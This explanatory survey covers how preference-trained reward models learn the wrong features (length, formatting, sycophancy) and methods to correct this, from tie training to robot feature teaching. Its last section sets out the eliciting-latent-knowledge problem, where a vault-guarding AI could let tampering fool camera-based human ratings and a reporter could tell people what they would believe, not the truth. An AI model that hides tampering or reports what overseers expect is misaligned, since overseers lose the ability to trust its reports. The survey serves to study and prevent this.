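Researchers noticed the problem in robots and simulated agents before chatbots became common. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) found that a model is more likely to learn the wrong reward when irrelevant features happen to vary with the relevant ones, when people make errors in their choices, or when the model can't observe some information. Agents trained on a wrong reward moved into situations unlike the ones people had judged, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

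*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it with a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin. The ambiguity is the same, although those agents learned from a reward for getting the coin rather than from people's choices.

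In language models, the usual examples are length, formatting and sycophancy. Moya and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on preferences favoured longer responses regardless of quality, agreed with users' stated beliefs, and overused numbered lists and similar markers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* adds an agreeable tone to these examples and treats them all as one problem, shortcut learning.

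These cases can have different causes, however. A reward model may give weight to length because longer responses happened to be more accurate, although no rater cared about length. Or the raters may have chosen longer responses because they were longer, in which case the model has correctly learned a feature that people use, even if they wouldn't endorse it. Predicting the raters' choices more accurately would correct the first problem but leave the second in place.

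### Does preference training strengthen style or honesty?

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied which features preference training changes inside a language model by making the training work only through features with readable descriptions. They froze all the weights of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

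The researchers then trained a small adapter that strengthens or weakens features based on the internal numbers at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference data, using a variant of DPO. Another language model sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" features concern things like punctuation and lists, and "alignment" features concern ethics, safety and honesty. The researchers also switched off the adapter's changes to each group to measure how much those changes helped lower the loss.

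| | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Style features, share of active features | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
| Alignment features, share of active features | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |

So the adapter did strengthen style at the expense of the group that includes honesty, and relied far more on the changes to style. But it's doubtful that ordinary preference training does the same. The adapter lowered the loss but made the models much worse. On a test of open-ended answers, the larger model's win rate against a reference model fell from 34.71% to 0.20%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to 0%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same model scored 78% in mathematics, so that training must have lowered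 the loss in a less destructive way. Also, the preference labels in UltraFeedback come from AI systems, and the automatic sorting of features agreed only moderately with people's sorting.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features. The larger model's loss was 2.62, slightly above the 2.46 it had reached when style could change and far below the untrained model's 6.09. Changing style was therefore an easy way to satisfy the preference data, but not the only one. The smaller model did worse without style changes, with a loss of 3.90. Truthfulness test scores rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the larger one.

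### Reading the features out of the data

Developers can also look for unwanted features in the preference data before training on them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from people's choices and uses AI annotators to test how well the principles explain them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a different method that doesn't need anyone to guess the features in advance:

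1. Turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs with high values of a feature and ask it to describe how the responses differ. Discard descriptions that don't predict the feature's value in other pairs.
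4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant.

The first three steps, which don't use people's choices, show which preferences a dataset could reveal. Choices can't reveal a preference about something that never differs between the responses. For example, annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differed more in content.

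Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The other five were HH-RLHF, an early collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness; LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots; a collection from Reddit; PKU-SafeRLHF; and the Tulu 3 mixture. The table gives some of the larger effects.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
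|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

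Some of these features made people more likely to choose a response in one dataset and less likely in another. Flippant jokes, for example, helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture gets contradictory evidence with no record of which dataset each choice came from.

The sustainability result shows how easily choices can mislead. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so people were rejecting irrelevant material. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn from these choices that sustainability is bad, and apply this to a question about reducing a factory's emissions.

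Together, the features predict choices reasonably well, achieving 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. The explanations matched at least one of the roughly four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Still, Movva and colleagues note that they can't tell whether a feature caused people's choices or was only correlated with them, and that a model can learn it in either case.

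The same choice can also reflect different tastes. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. With 16 conversations from one person, the researchers could adjust that person's weight on this feature and predict their other choices slightly better.

### Changing the labels

If developers know that a dataset rewards something they don't want, they can correct the labels. In LMArena, the refusal feature was active mostly on pairs where one response properly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and people usually chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of this feature and trained a new reward model.

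On a separate test, a reward model trained on the original data picked the safe response 8.9% of the time, although guessing would give 25%. Reversing a small number of labels in the training data raised this to 46.2% without significantly changing the model's scores on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions. The visitors to LMArena had expressed their preferences accurately enough, but the researchers overruled some of them to get this improvement.

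### Separating spurious from intended factors

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) instead try to remove the unwanted feature from the model's representation. They assume that hidden factors generated each text. Engineers supply one measurable sign of the bias, such as a response's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. The method then separates the factors that vary with this sign from those that are statistically independent of it, and trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the independent ones.

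The main theorem gives conditions for recovering exactly the information in the independent factors. The sign of bias must take at least two values, and the distribution of the other factors must change enough between them. In practice, a network compresses each text into two lists of numbers from which another network can reconstruct it. Another term in the loss penalises any dependence between the first list and the sign of bias. The reward model takes only the first list as input.

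To test this on sycophancy, Ng and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests an answer, and added "Yes, you are right." to some responses. The phrase appeared mostly in correct responses during training, and they then weakened or reversed this link for testing. In another experiment, shoe reviews that mentioned colour were always positive in training and those that mentioned size were always negative. The table shows each reward model's accuracy in its worst test condition.

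| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Earlier method that penalises dependence on the bias | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The method beats the alternatives, but 60% is not much better than guessing. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on both lists of numbers together scored 55%, so most of the gain over the ordinary model's 31% came from the new representation as a whole. Separating the factors added only 5 points, though it had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The experiments covered only small, older language models and biases that the researchers had inserted themselves.

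The theorem guarantees independence from the sign of bias, which isn't always what people want. Complete answers tend to be longer, so completeness isn't independent of length. If length is the sign of bias, the method should discard completeness too. In the earlier example, where accuracy and length always went together, it would have to discard both.

A second theorem covers the case where nobody can name the bias. The method compares several raters and keeps the factors they all rely on. These are the intended factors if every rater uses all of them and no spurious factor influences every rater. Movva and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the last condition, since structured formatting predicted choices in multiple datasets. If every rater favors headings, the method would wrongly include headings among the intended factors.

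### Training on ties

Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose, keeps the usual loss and the usual form of data. Developers collect pairs of responses that are equally good, label one of each pair as the winner at random, and add these pairs to the training set. If R is the difference in reward between the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

−½ · [ln σ(R) + ln σ(−R)].

The loss on a tie is lowest when R is zero, meaning the model gives both responses the same reward. If the two responses are equally accurate but one is longer by one unit, R = w_l. The loss is then 1.13 for a model with weights of (0, 2), 0.81 at (1, 1), and 0.69, the minimum, at (2, 0). All three sets of weights still predict the original choices equally well, so only the loss on the ties differs, and training moves to (2, 0).

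Asking people to compare short accurate responses with long inaccurate ones, as in the earlier example, could do the same, but only for a feature that someone has thought of. Ties can also reduce the weight on features nobody has noticed, if some of the tied responses happen to differ in them. Training on ties also stops changing a weight once it reaches zero, whereas too many examples of short responses beating long ones could teach the model that length is bad.

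Moya and colleagues tested ties on the neural network that had stayed at 25% when the correlations were reversed. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, it reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance from a convention centre, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as street number and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training.

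| Training data | Correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties made up 30% in both cases, so the extra 10 points in the last column must come from the kind of tie, not the amount of data. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely fell.

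In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues study which ties to use. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same reward, so they pick the ties on which the rewards differ most. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to R · tanh(R/2), where R is the difference in reward, so a tie with a difference of 2 is about 12 times as useful as one with a difference of 0.5. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a task where safe responses usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

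In these experiments, the researchers made ties by altering features they knew were irrelevant. With natural data, a large difference in reward could also mean that the pair isn't a tie, because the model detected a real difference in quality that the annotator missed. Choosing the ties with the largest differences might then select pairs the annotators mislabeled. Nobody has yet tested the method on natural preference data, and the researchers leave open how to construct reliable ties.

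The method also depends on who decides that two responses are equally good. A reader commenting on the blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* distinguished responses that look good after a quick check from those that look good after a careful one. Carefully judged ties can teach a model to ignore features that impress only a hurried reader. The person who replied agreed that the method can't go further than that, so flaws that even careful judges miss will remain.

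Ties also preserve any bias the rater has. Suppose a rater's own weights are 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for length. This rater will call two responses equal when one is more accurate by one unit and the other is longer by three. A model that gives them equal rewards must have w_a = 3 · w_l, and the ordinary choices still require w_a + w_l = 2, so its weights must be 1.5 and 0.5, exactly matching the rater's bias toward length. To remove that bias, someone has to tell the model that length shouldn't count.

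## Can people teach a reward model its features directly?

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee across a table. Its owner cares how far the mug tilts and how close it comes to a laptop, but the robot may not represent either feature. As earlier examples showed, the owner's choices between paths can then teach the robot the wrong objective, and even if it represents both features, it may not be able to tell from those choices which one mattered. Robotics researchers have therefore tried asking people about the features themselves.

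### Four requirements and a formula

Bobu and colleagues set four requirements for a robot's representation:

1. It contains everything relevant to the task, so that the person's true objective can be expressed in it.
2. It contains nothing irrelevant.
3. People can teach it with little time and effort.
4. People can understand it.

They combine the first three in a score:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R).

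For each situation, φ_H is the person's list of numbers and φ_R is the robot's. F is a table of weights that translates the robot's numbers into an estimate of the person's, and the sum totals that estimate's squared errors over all situations. The last term adds a penalty of λ for every number in the robot's list, which discourages irrelevant features. F has to be linear because a simple translation takes few examples to learn. The fourth requirement has no term, but once the robot has learned the translation, it can show people example situations labelled with its estimates.

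Suppose the person's two numbers are tilt and distance from the laptop. Three candidate representations score as follows:

- **A rotated copy.** The robot stores (tilt + distance)/√2 and (tilt − distance)/√2. Neither number means much to a person, but their sum divided by √2 is the tilt, and their difference divided by √2 is the distance. The error is zero and the score is −2λ.
- **A raw image of 10,000 numbers.** If we generously assume that weighted sums of the pixels give both tilt and distance, the error is again zero, but the score is −10,000λ.
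- **Distance alone.** Some error E remains, because distance can't fully predict tilt. The score is −E − λ.

The third candidate beats the first whenever E is less than λ. So λ determines when it is acceptable to leave out something the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 in their calculations. The rotated copy then scores −0.0002 and the image −1, so a robot that ignores tilt counts as better aligned than the image if E is below 0.9999.

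E also depends on the units. Measuring tilt in degrees instead of radians multiplies tilt's contribution to E by about 3,300, which could reverse the ranking. E also reflects how much tilt varies rather than how much it matters. If the mug tips only once in a thousand trips, tilt may add little to the error, even though that one trip ruins the laptop. To correct for this, someone would have to scale the person's features by their importance, which is part of what the robot is trying to learn.

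Bobu and colleagues offer no practical way to maximise the score, since nobody can read φ_H directly. They reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that more structured representations can fit people better but take more human effort to build. Researchers have tried several ways of using that effort.

### Which feature mattered?

One way is to ask for a reason along with each choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for a simulated car. Its reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. A person watched two drives, picked one, and named the feature most responsible for the choice. For features where more is better, the model gives feature f this chance of being named:

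P(f) = e^(β · θ_f · |Δ_f|) / Σ e^(β · θ_i · |Δ_i|).

Here θ_f is the feature's weight, Δ_f is how much the two drives differ in it, and β measures how reliably people answer.

Suppose the coffee robot already measures uprightness and distance, and the preferred path is better by one unit on each. Weights of (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) explain the choice equally well. With β at 2.5, a value from the researchers' simulations, the person has a 92% chance of naming uprightness under the first pair and an 8% chance under the second. That answer shifts the odds between the two pairs by a factor of 12.

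Ten people each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. Basu and colleagues fitted a reward to each set and used each to drive the car in ten new scenes. Participants preferred the drive from the reward fitted with the extra answers 74% of the time. The study matched the number of comparisons but not the time spent on them, though participants said the extra work was worthwhile.

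In a pilot, people also made more accurate choices when they had to name a feature. For a reward difference of 0.5, the fitted reliabilities imply that they picked the better drive 94% of the time, compared with 69% without the extra question. The question may have made them think harder, but they also had easier comparisons to make, because the program favoured pairs of drives that differed in only a few features when it asked the extra question.

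The method can only identify features the robot already has and can describe to people. If tilt isn't on the list, a person who cares about it has to choose something else or say "I don't know". If they choose the closest option, perhaps "smooth movement", they give the robot explicit evidence for the wrong feature.

### Demonstrating one feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, which Bobu and three colleagues published in 2021, lets people add a missing feature. To teach the robot about tilt, a person moves its arm by hand from a position where the mug is badly tilted to one where it is upright. The recorded movement is called a feature trace. The person gives no numbers. The method assumes only that the feature decreases along the trace, so each position should have a higher value than every later one, and a trace of 20 positions provides 20 × 19/2 = 190 comparisons. A network learns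 the feature from these comparisons, and the robot adds it to its list of features before fitting the reward.

A 2022 follow-up reported by Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with learning a reward directly from the robot's raw observations. When experts taught the features on a physical arm, the alignment error was a third as large. With noisier features, such as those novices taught in a simulator, much of the advantage disappeared, and the error could be about as large as with raw observations.

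One difficulty is that the person has to isolate the feature. If someone always moves the mug away from the laptop while straightening it, tilt and closeness to the laptop decrease together in the traces. The robot then can't tell which one it is supposed to learn, which is the ambiguity the traces were meant to remove. Varying the starting points and routes would help, but the person has to know to do this, and each new feature needs its own traces.

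### Which behaviours are similar?

People can't always divide what matters to them into parts they could teach separately, so in *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three paths and ask which two are most similar. AligNet's human data came from the same kind of question about pictures.

The argument for asking people about similarity instead of preference is that preferences change while the features stay the same. An owner may want the robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table in case it slips, but to carry things well above the table when steam from a meal interferes with its vision. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but a single espresso can go next to it to leave the rest of the table clear. Two paths at the same height and the same distance from the laptop are similar in all of these cases. The robot can therefore learn one representation from many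 people's similarity judgments and fit a separate reward on top of it for each person or occasion.

Training uses the loss

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where A and P are the two similar paths, N is the other one, d is the squared distance between two representations, and α is a margin. The loss is computed twice, with A and P swapped the second time. For example, suppose the robot describes a path by how close it comes to the laptop and how far it swings to the left. The two similar paths are (0, 0) and (0, 2), the third is (1, 0), and α is 1. The first calculation gives 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 − 5 + 1 = 0, for a total of 4. If training shrinks the second number to a tenth of its size, the total falls to 0.04. The robot has learned to pay little attention to swings to the left, though nobody mentioned them.

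Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated users who judged similarity by four known features. In the harder task, a path for a robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. With 1,000 similarity questions, the method recovered the features better than any alternative and produced more accurate rewards. The alternatives included networks pretrained on 1,000 preference questions, which often did worse than a network with random weights. The researchers suggest that preference training taught these networks features that merely correlated with the simulated users' choices, and that this bias was worse than starting with none.

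They then recruited ten people, mostly with technical backgrounds, for a version with two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The representation learned from everyone's similarity answers predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network. It also led to better rewards, including for people whose similarity answers it had not been trained on. However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

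Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. If one pair of paths matches in height and another in distance, choosing the "most similar" pair means deciding which feature matters more, so preferences can influence similarity judgments too. The researchers had also described both features to the participants in advance, and they admit that this almost "engineered" what people paid attention to. The study shows that similarity questions can recover features the experimenters already knew about and could have programmed directly. A harder test is whether the questions can reveal features that nobody thought to list.

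In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) deliberately make similarity between representations reflect human preference. A person ranks three videos of a robot, and training moves the representation of the best video closer to that of the second-best than to that of the worst. They use the human feedback only to train this representation. They then compute the reward by matching a new video's features to those of preferred behaviour, so they don't need to train a separate reward network.

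This is one of the few methods with results on physical robots. Tian and colleagues generated many artificial rankings from 20 human ones and used the artificial rankings to adjust robots for three tasks: grasping a bag of crisps, picking up a cup and putting a fork in a bowl. A robot that had often squeezed the middle of the bag learned to hold it by the edges. The researchers report needing a fifth of the usual human data, which saves considerable time because 200 rankings for one task took about a day to collect. But the representation is fitted to one set of preferences, so someone who wanted the opposite behaviour would probably have to provide new rankings. Bobu and colleagues designed their approach to avoid this.

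### Giving a reason in words

A list of features limits the reasons people can give, but free text doesn't. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a sentence to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses an existing language model to turn the sentence into a list of numbers, ψ. It then splits the representation φ of each path into a part along ψ and a remainder:

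φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into a part that the reason explains and a part that it doesn't. The model is trained to predict the person's choice from the first part alone. A stricter version also penalises the squared difference between the two paths in the second part. The looser version only encourages the paths to differ more in the first part than in the second. Both versions include another term that stops the first part from accounting for the entire reward.

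Suppose a robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube is always red. The preferred path scores 1 point higher than the other path on the part of the reward along ψ, and 3 points higher on the rest, which tracks colour. An ordinary reward model adds the two differences and gives the preferred path a 98% chance of being chosen, so further training changes it little. ReCouPLe uses only the difference of 1, which gives 73%, and its strict version adds a penalty proportional to 3² = 9. Training with this penalty therefore increases the difference along ψ and removes the difference that tracks colour.

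Hwang and colleagues tested four such tasks in simulation, then swapped the cubes' colours. The table shows how often the reward models trained on one or two tasks still ranked the right path higher. The last column is for the strict version.

| Task and input | Choices only, one task | Choices only, two tasks | Choices and reasons, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, positions | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
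| Place, positions | 83.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Pick, images | 16.7% | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Push, images | 61.0% | 67.3% | 98.7% |

Reasons helped a lot, especially with images, where colour is easy to extract. Accuracy on the first task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason. Varying the wording helped slightly. The gains were less consistent when the models trained on all four tasks using positions, and on one task the strict version did worse than training on choices alone.

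However, the robot can't learn what "larger" looks like from the sentence alone. The language model supplies a direction, and the network that represents the paths learns which feature to encode along it. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could satisfy the loss by encoding redness along ψ. In these experiments, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, but the reason was always the same. Only size fits the shared direction in every task, so the network probably learned much of what "larger" looks like from the variation between tasks.

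A program also generated all the choices and reasons. Real people may give incomplete reasons. Suppose someone says they prefer a path "because it stays away from the laptop", but they also care that it keeps the mug more upright. The strict version penalises any reward for uprightness in that comparison. Other comparisons in which the person mentions spills could restore that reward, but the model would tend to lose a feature that the person cares about and never mentions. The looser version is safer here, and it did better in a simulated test with varied reasons and misleading background colours.

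Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did collect reasons from people. Their data are 350 comparisons between paths in a two-dimensional driving simulator, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learns to predict both the choices and the tags. Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the rate of reaching the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%. The robot that scored 67.5% had no human reward, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

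The tags also have less influence on the reward in this design, because a network can learn to predict "safe clearance" with one part of its representation and compute the reward from another. Hwang and colleagues tested a comparable method, which added a separate loss for the reason but didn't split the reward. On the image version of the pick task, it raised accuracy after the colour swap only from 16.7% to 29.0%.

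### From a description to reward terms

Language can also help people decide what the features should be before they compare any behaviour. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for people without technical training:

1. List the task's objectives, and keep asking why each one matters. For a car, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both lead to "minimise cost". Then choose something measurable for each underlying objective, such as the cost of the trip in dollars.
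2. Draw a graph of which measurements cause which, and find the cheapest set that covers them all. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its causes are covered.
3. Find the weights by asking people to choose between invented outcomes.

For the coffee robot, "keep the mug upright" and "move smoothly" might both lead to "don't spill". If tilt and jerky movement are the only causes of spills, and each costs 1 to measure while a spill sensor costs 5, the second step chooses tilt and jerkiness. But the reward is a weighted sum, so it can't express that a 10-degree tilt is harmless while a 60-degree tilt empties the mug, unless someone builds that threshold into the feature. It also penalises tilting an empty mug. Shi and Knox warn against rewarding the way people think a task should be done instead of its outcome, but replacing spills with tilt moves back towards doing that.

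In the third step, each question is designed to rule out about half of the remaining combinations of weights, so ten answers would leave about a thousandth of them. But one wrong answer can permanently exclude the right weights, and the drivers in the study by Basu and colleagues made mistakes. Shi and Knox prove results about the algorithms but report no experiments, so we don't yet know whether non-experts can follow the procedure.

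### Correcting the feature list

People may find it easier to notice a missing feature when they see the robot do something wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that edits the robot's features in response to written corrections. If a user writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three kinds of edit:

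1. Add a feature for distance from the laptop, and write the code that computes it.
2. Generalise the feature to other electronic devices, such as phones.
3. Remove features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

Once the correction has determined what to measure, the robot uses demonstrations to estimate the weights, which set how much each feature counts and in which direction.

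The researchers scored each robot from 0, for the worst possible path, to 1, for the best. In a simple grid world where all three edits were necessary, FLEX scored 0.99. A system that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored 0.83. A system that asked the language model to rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78. In longer sequences with a simulated arm, the other systems got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features.

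Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm in five rounds per task. They rated FLEX above both the adding system and the removing system for understanding their intent. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. But the researchers assigned the participants a preference and showed them the desired path next to the robot's current one, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

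FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but less well for personal ones. An owner who wants to protect one expensive laptop may not mind coffee near an old phone, yet the generalised feature treats both devices alike. The system also doesn't use corrections to infer how strong a preference is. If a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the weight on distance doesn't change, so the user has to give a new demonstration to change it.

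### Effort, omissions and evidence

The amounts of human input below aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and a similarity judgment takes less thought than a well-designed demonstration.

| What people provide | Amount in the tests | What happens to a feature they don't mention | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature behind a choice | 20 answers per person | The robot can still learn it from the choices if it is on the list | 10 people, simulated car |
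| Demonstrations of a feature | Separate traces for each feature | The robot doesn't acquire it | Experts, physical arm |
| Similarity judgments | 100 per person, pooled | It can still affect their answers | 10 people, simulated arm |
| Rankings of videos | 20 rankings | It can still affect their rankings | Physical robot, three tasks |
| Reasons in free text | None from people | Training may suppress it | Simulated users and arm |
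| Written corrections | Five rounds per task | The language model may add or remove it | 12 people, simulated arm, with a check on physical demonstrations |

Similarity judgments and rankings have an advantage when people can't say what matters to them, because a feature can influence an answer without anyone naming it. But, as with preference data for chatbots, the examples have to vary in that feature. Similarity judgments take the most effort at the start, which is worthwhile only if many people or tasks share the representation. For one user who cares about two features and can name them, a couple of written corrections would probably take less effort.

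A robot might also detect a missing feature itself. Suppose it represents only speed and height, and its owner keeps pushing the mug away from the laptop. If no weights on speed and height explain the pushes, the robot could ask for a new feature instead of fitting the wrong reward. Bobu and colleagues describe existing methods for this, some based on the robot's confidence in its explanation and others on disagreement between several networks. But careless pushes are also hard to explain. Over many corrections, the careless pushes should average out while those caused by the missing feature keep going in the same direction, but a robot holding hot coffee over a laptop has to decide after one or two.

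## What if people cannot recognise the feature themselves?

All the methods so far depend on someone perceiving the feature. The coffee robot's owner can see the mug tilt, and her choices reflect it even if she never mentions it. But suppose she watches a video and can't tell whether coffee dripped into the laptop. Her label then records whether the laptop looked dry, and a model that fits her labels perfectly may learn "looks dry" instead of "is dry".

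In this case she could open the laptop and check. The problem is harder when nobody can check, even though the model has the information.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives this problem its name. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but doesn't report. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people rate highly.

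Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the footage. If a sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, people will rate that sequence as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe. But the predictor can't forecast the footage accurately without accounting for the picture, so its internal numbers must reflect the tampering somehow.

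The researchers therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious method is to train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. At least two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words.
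- The human simulator takes the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from it, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

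When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answer, so no number of extra labels of this kind would favour one reporter over the other. In the earlier example about accuracy and length, people could distinguish the two explanations with a well-chosen comparison. Here the reporters differ only on the hidden theft, which people can't label correctly.

When people label a feature they cannot recognise, their mistakes favour a reporter that predicts what a person would say (the human simulator) over one that reports what the model knows (the direct translator). Suppose a diamond has been stolen but still appears on camera, so a person answers "yes" when asked whether it is there. If each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%, the human simulator gives "yes" 99% and the direct translator gives it 1%. This one wrong label therefore shifts the odds by a factor of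 99 towards the human simulator.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test remedies on paper. One side proposes a training method, and the other looks for a plausible case in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter. A single case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method, because they want one that keeps working as models become more capable.

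Some remedies rely on better labels. For example, one person could tamper with the vault in a way that fools an observer and then label the footage correctly. That would catch a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that imitates someone who checks for every trick people know. AI assistants could teach people new tricks, but training might give the predictor knowledge that would take far more work to discover and explain through ordinary science. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond", which the researchers call an ontology mismatch.

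Other remedies add a penalty to the reporter's loss that should fall more heavily on the human simulator:

| What training penalises | Why the human simulator might pay more | When the penalty fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It contains a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor is so large that translating it is even more complex |
| Computation | It interprets the footage from scratch, while the translator reuses the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training cases is cheap to imitate |
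| Reading late stages of the predictor's calculation | It needs the finished footage | The predictor works out what people will believe before it works out what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | It checks for the original predictor and answers nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistency between similar cases | It reports tampering only when people could notice | It finds a false story that is consistent |

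The complexity penalty stops working as the predictor grows. As an invented example, suppose a model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe, and direct translation takes 10 units for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and ours. With 50 layers, the penalty favours the direct translator, which takes only 500 units, but with 200 layers the translator takes 2,000 units and the penalty favours the model of human reasoning instead.

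None of these remedies works in every case the researchers could imagine. The penalty on computation came closest, especially when combined with consistency checks. The researchers couldn't rule out a training set on which honest translation takes the least computation of any way to give acceptable answers, but they didn't know how to construct one. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

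Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then invited the public to propose solutions. *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for overcoming all the counterexamples it had already listed. One winning proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in the answer when the situation barely changes. In its example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the vault has changed. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator.

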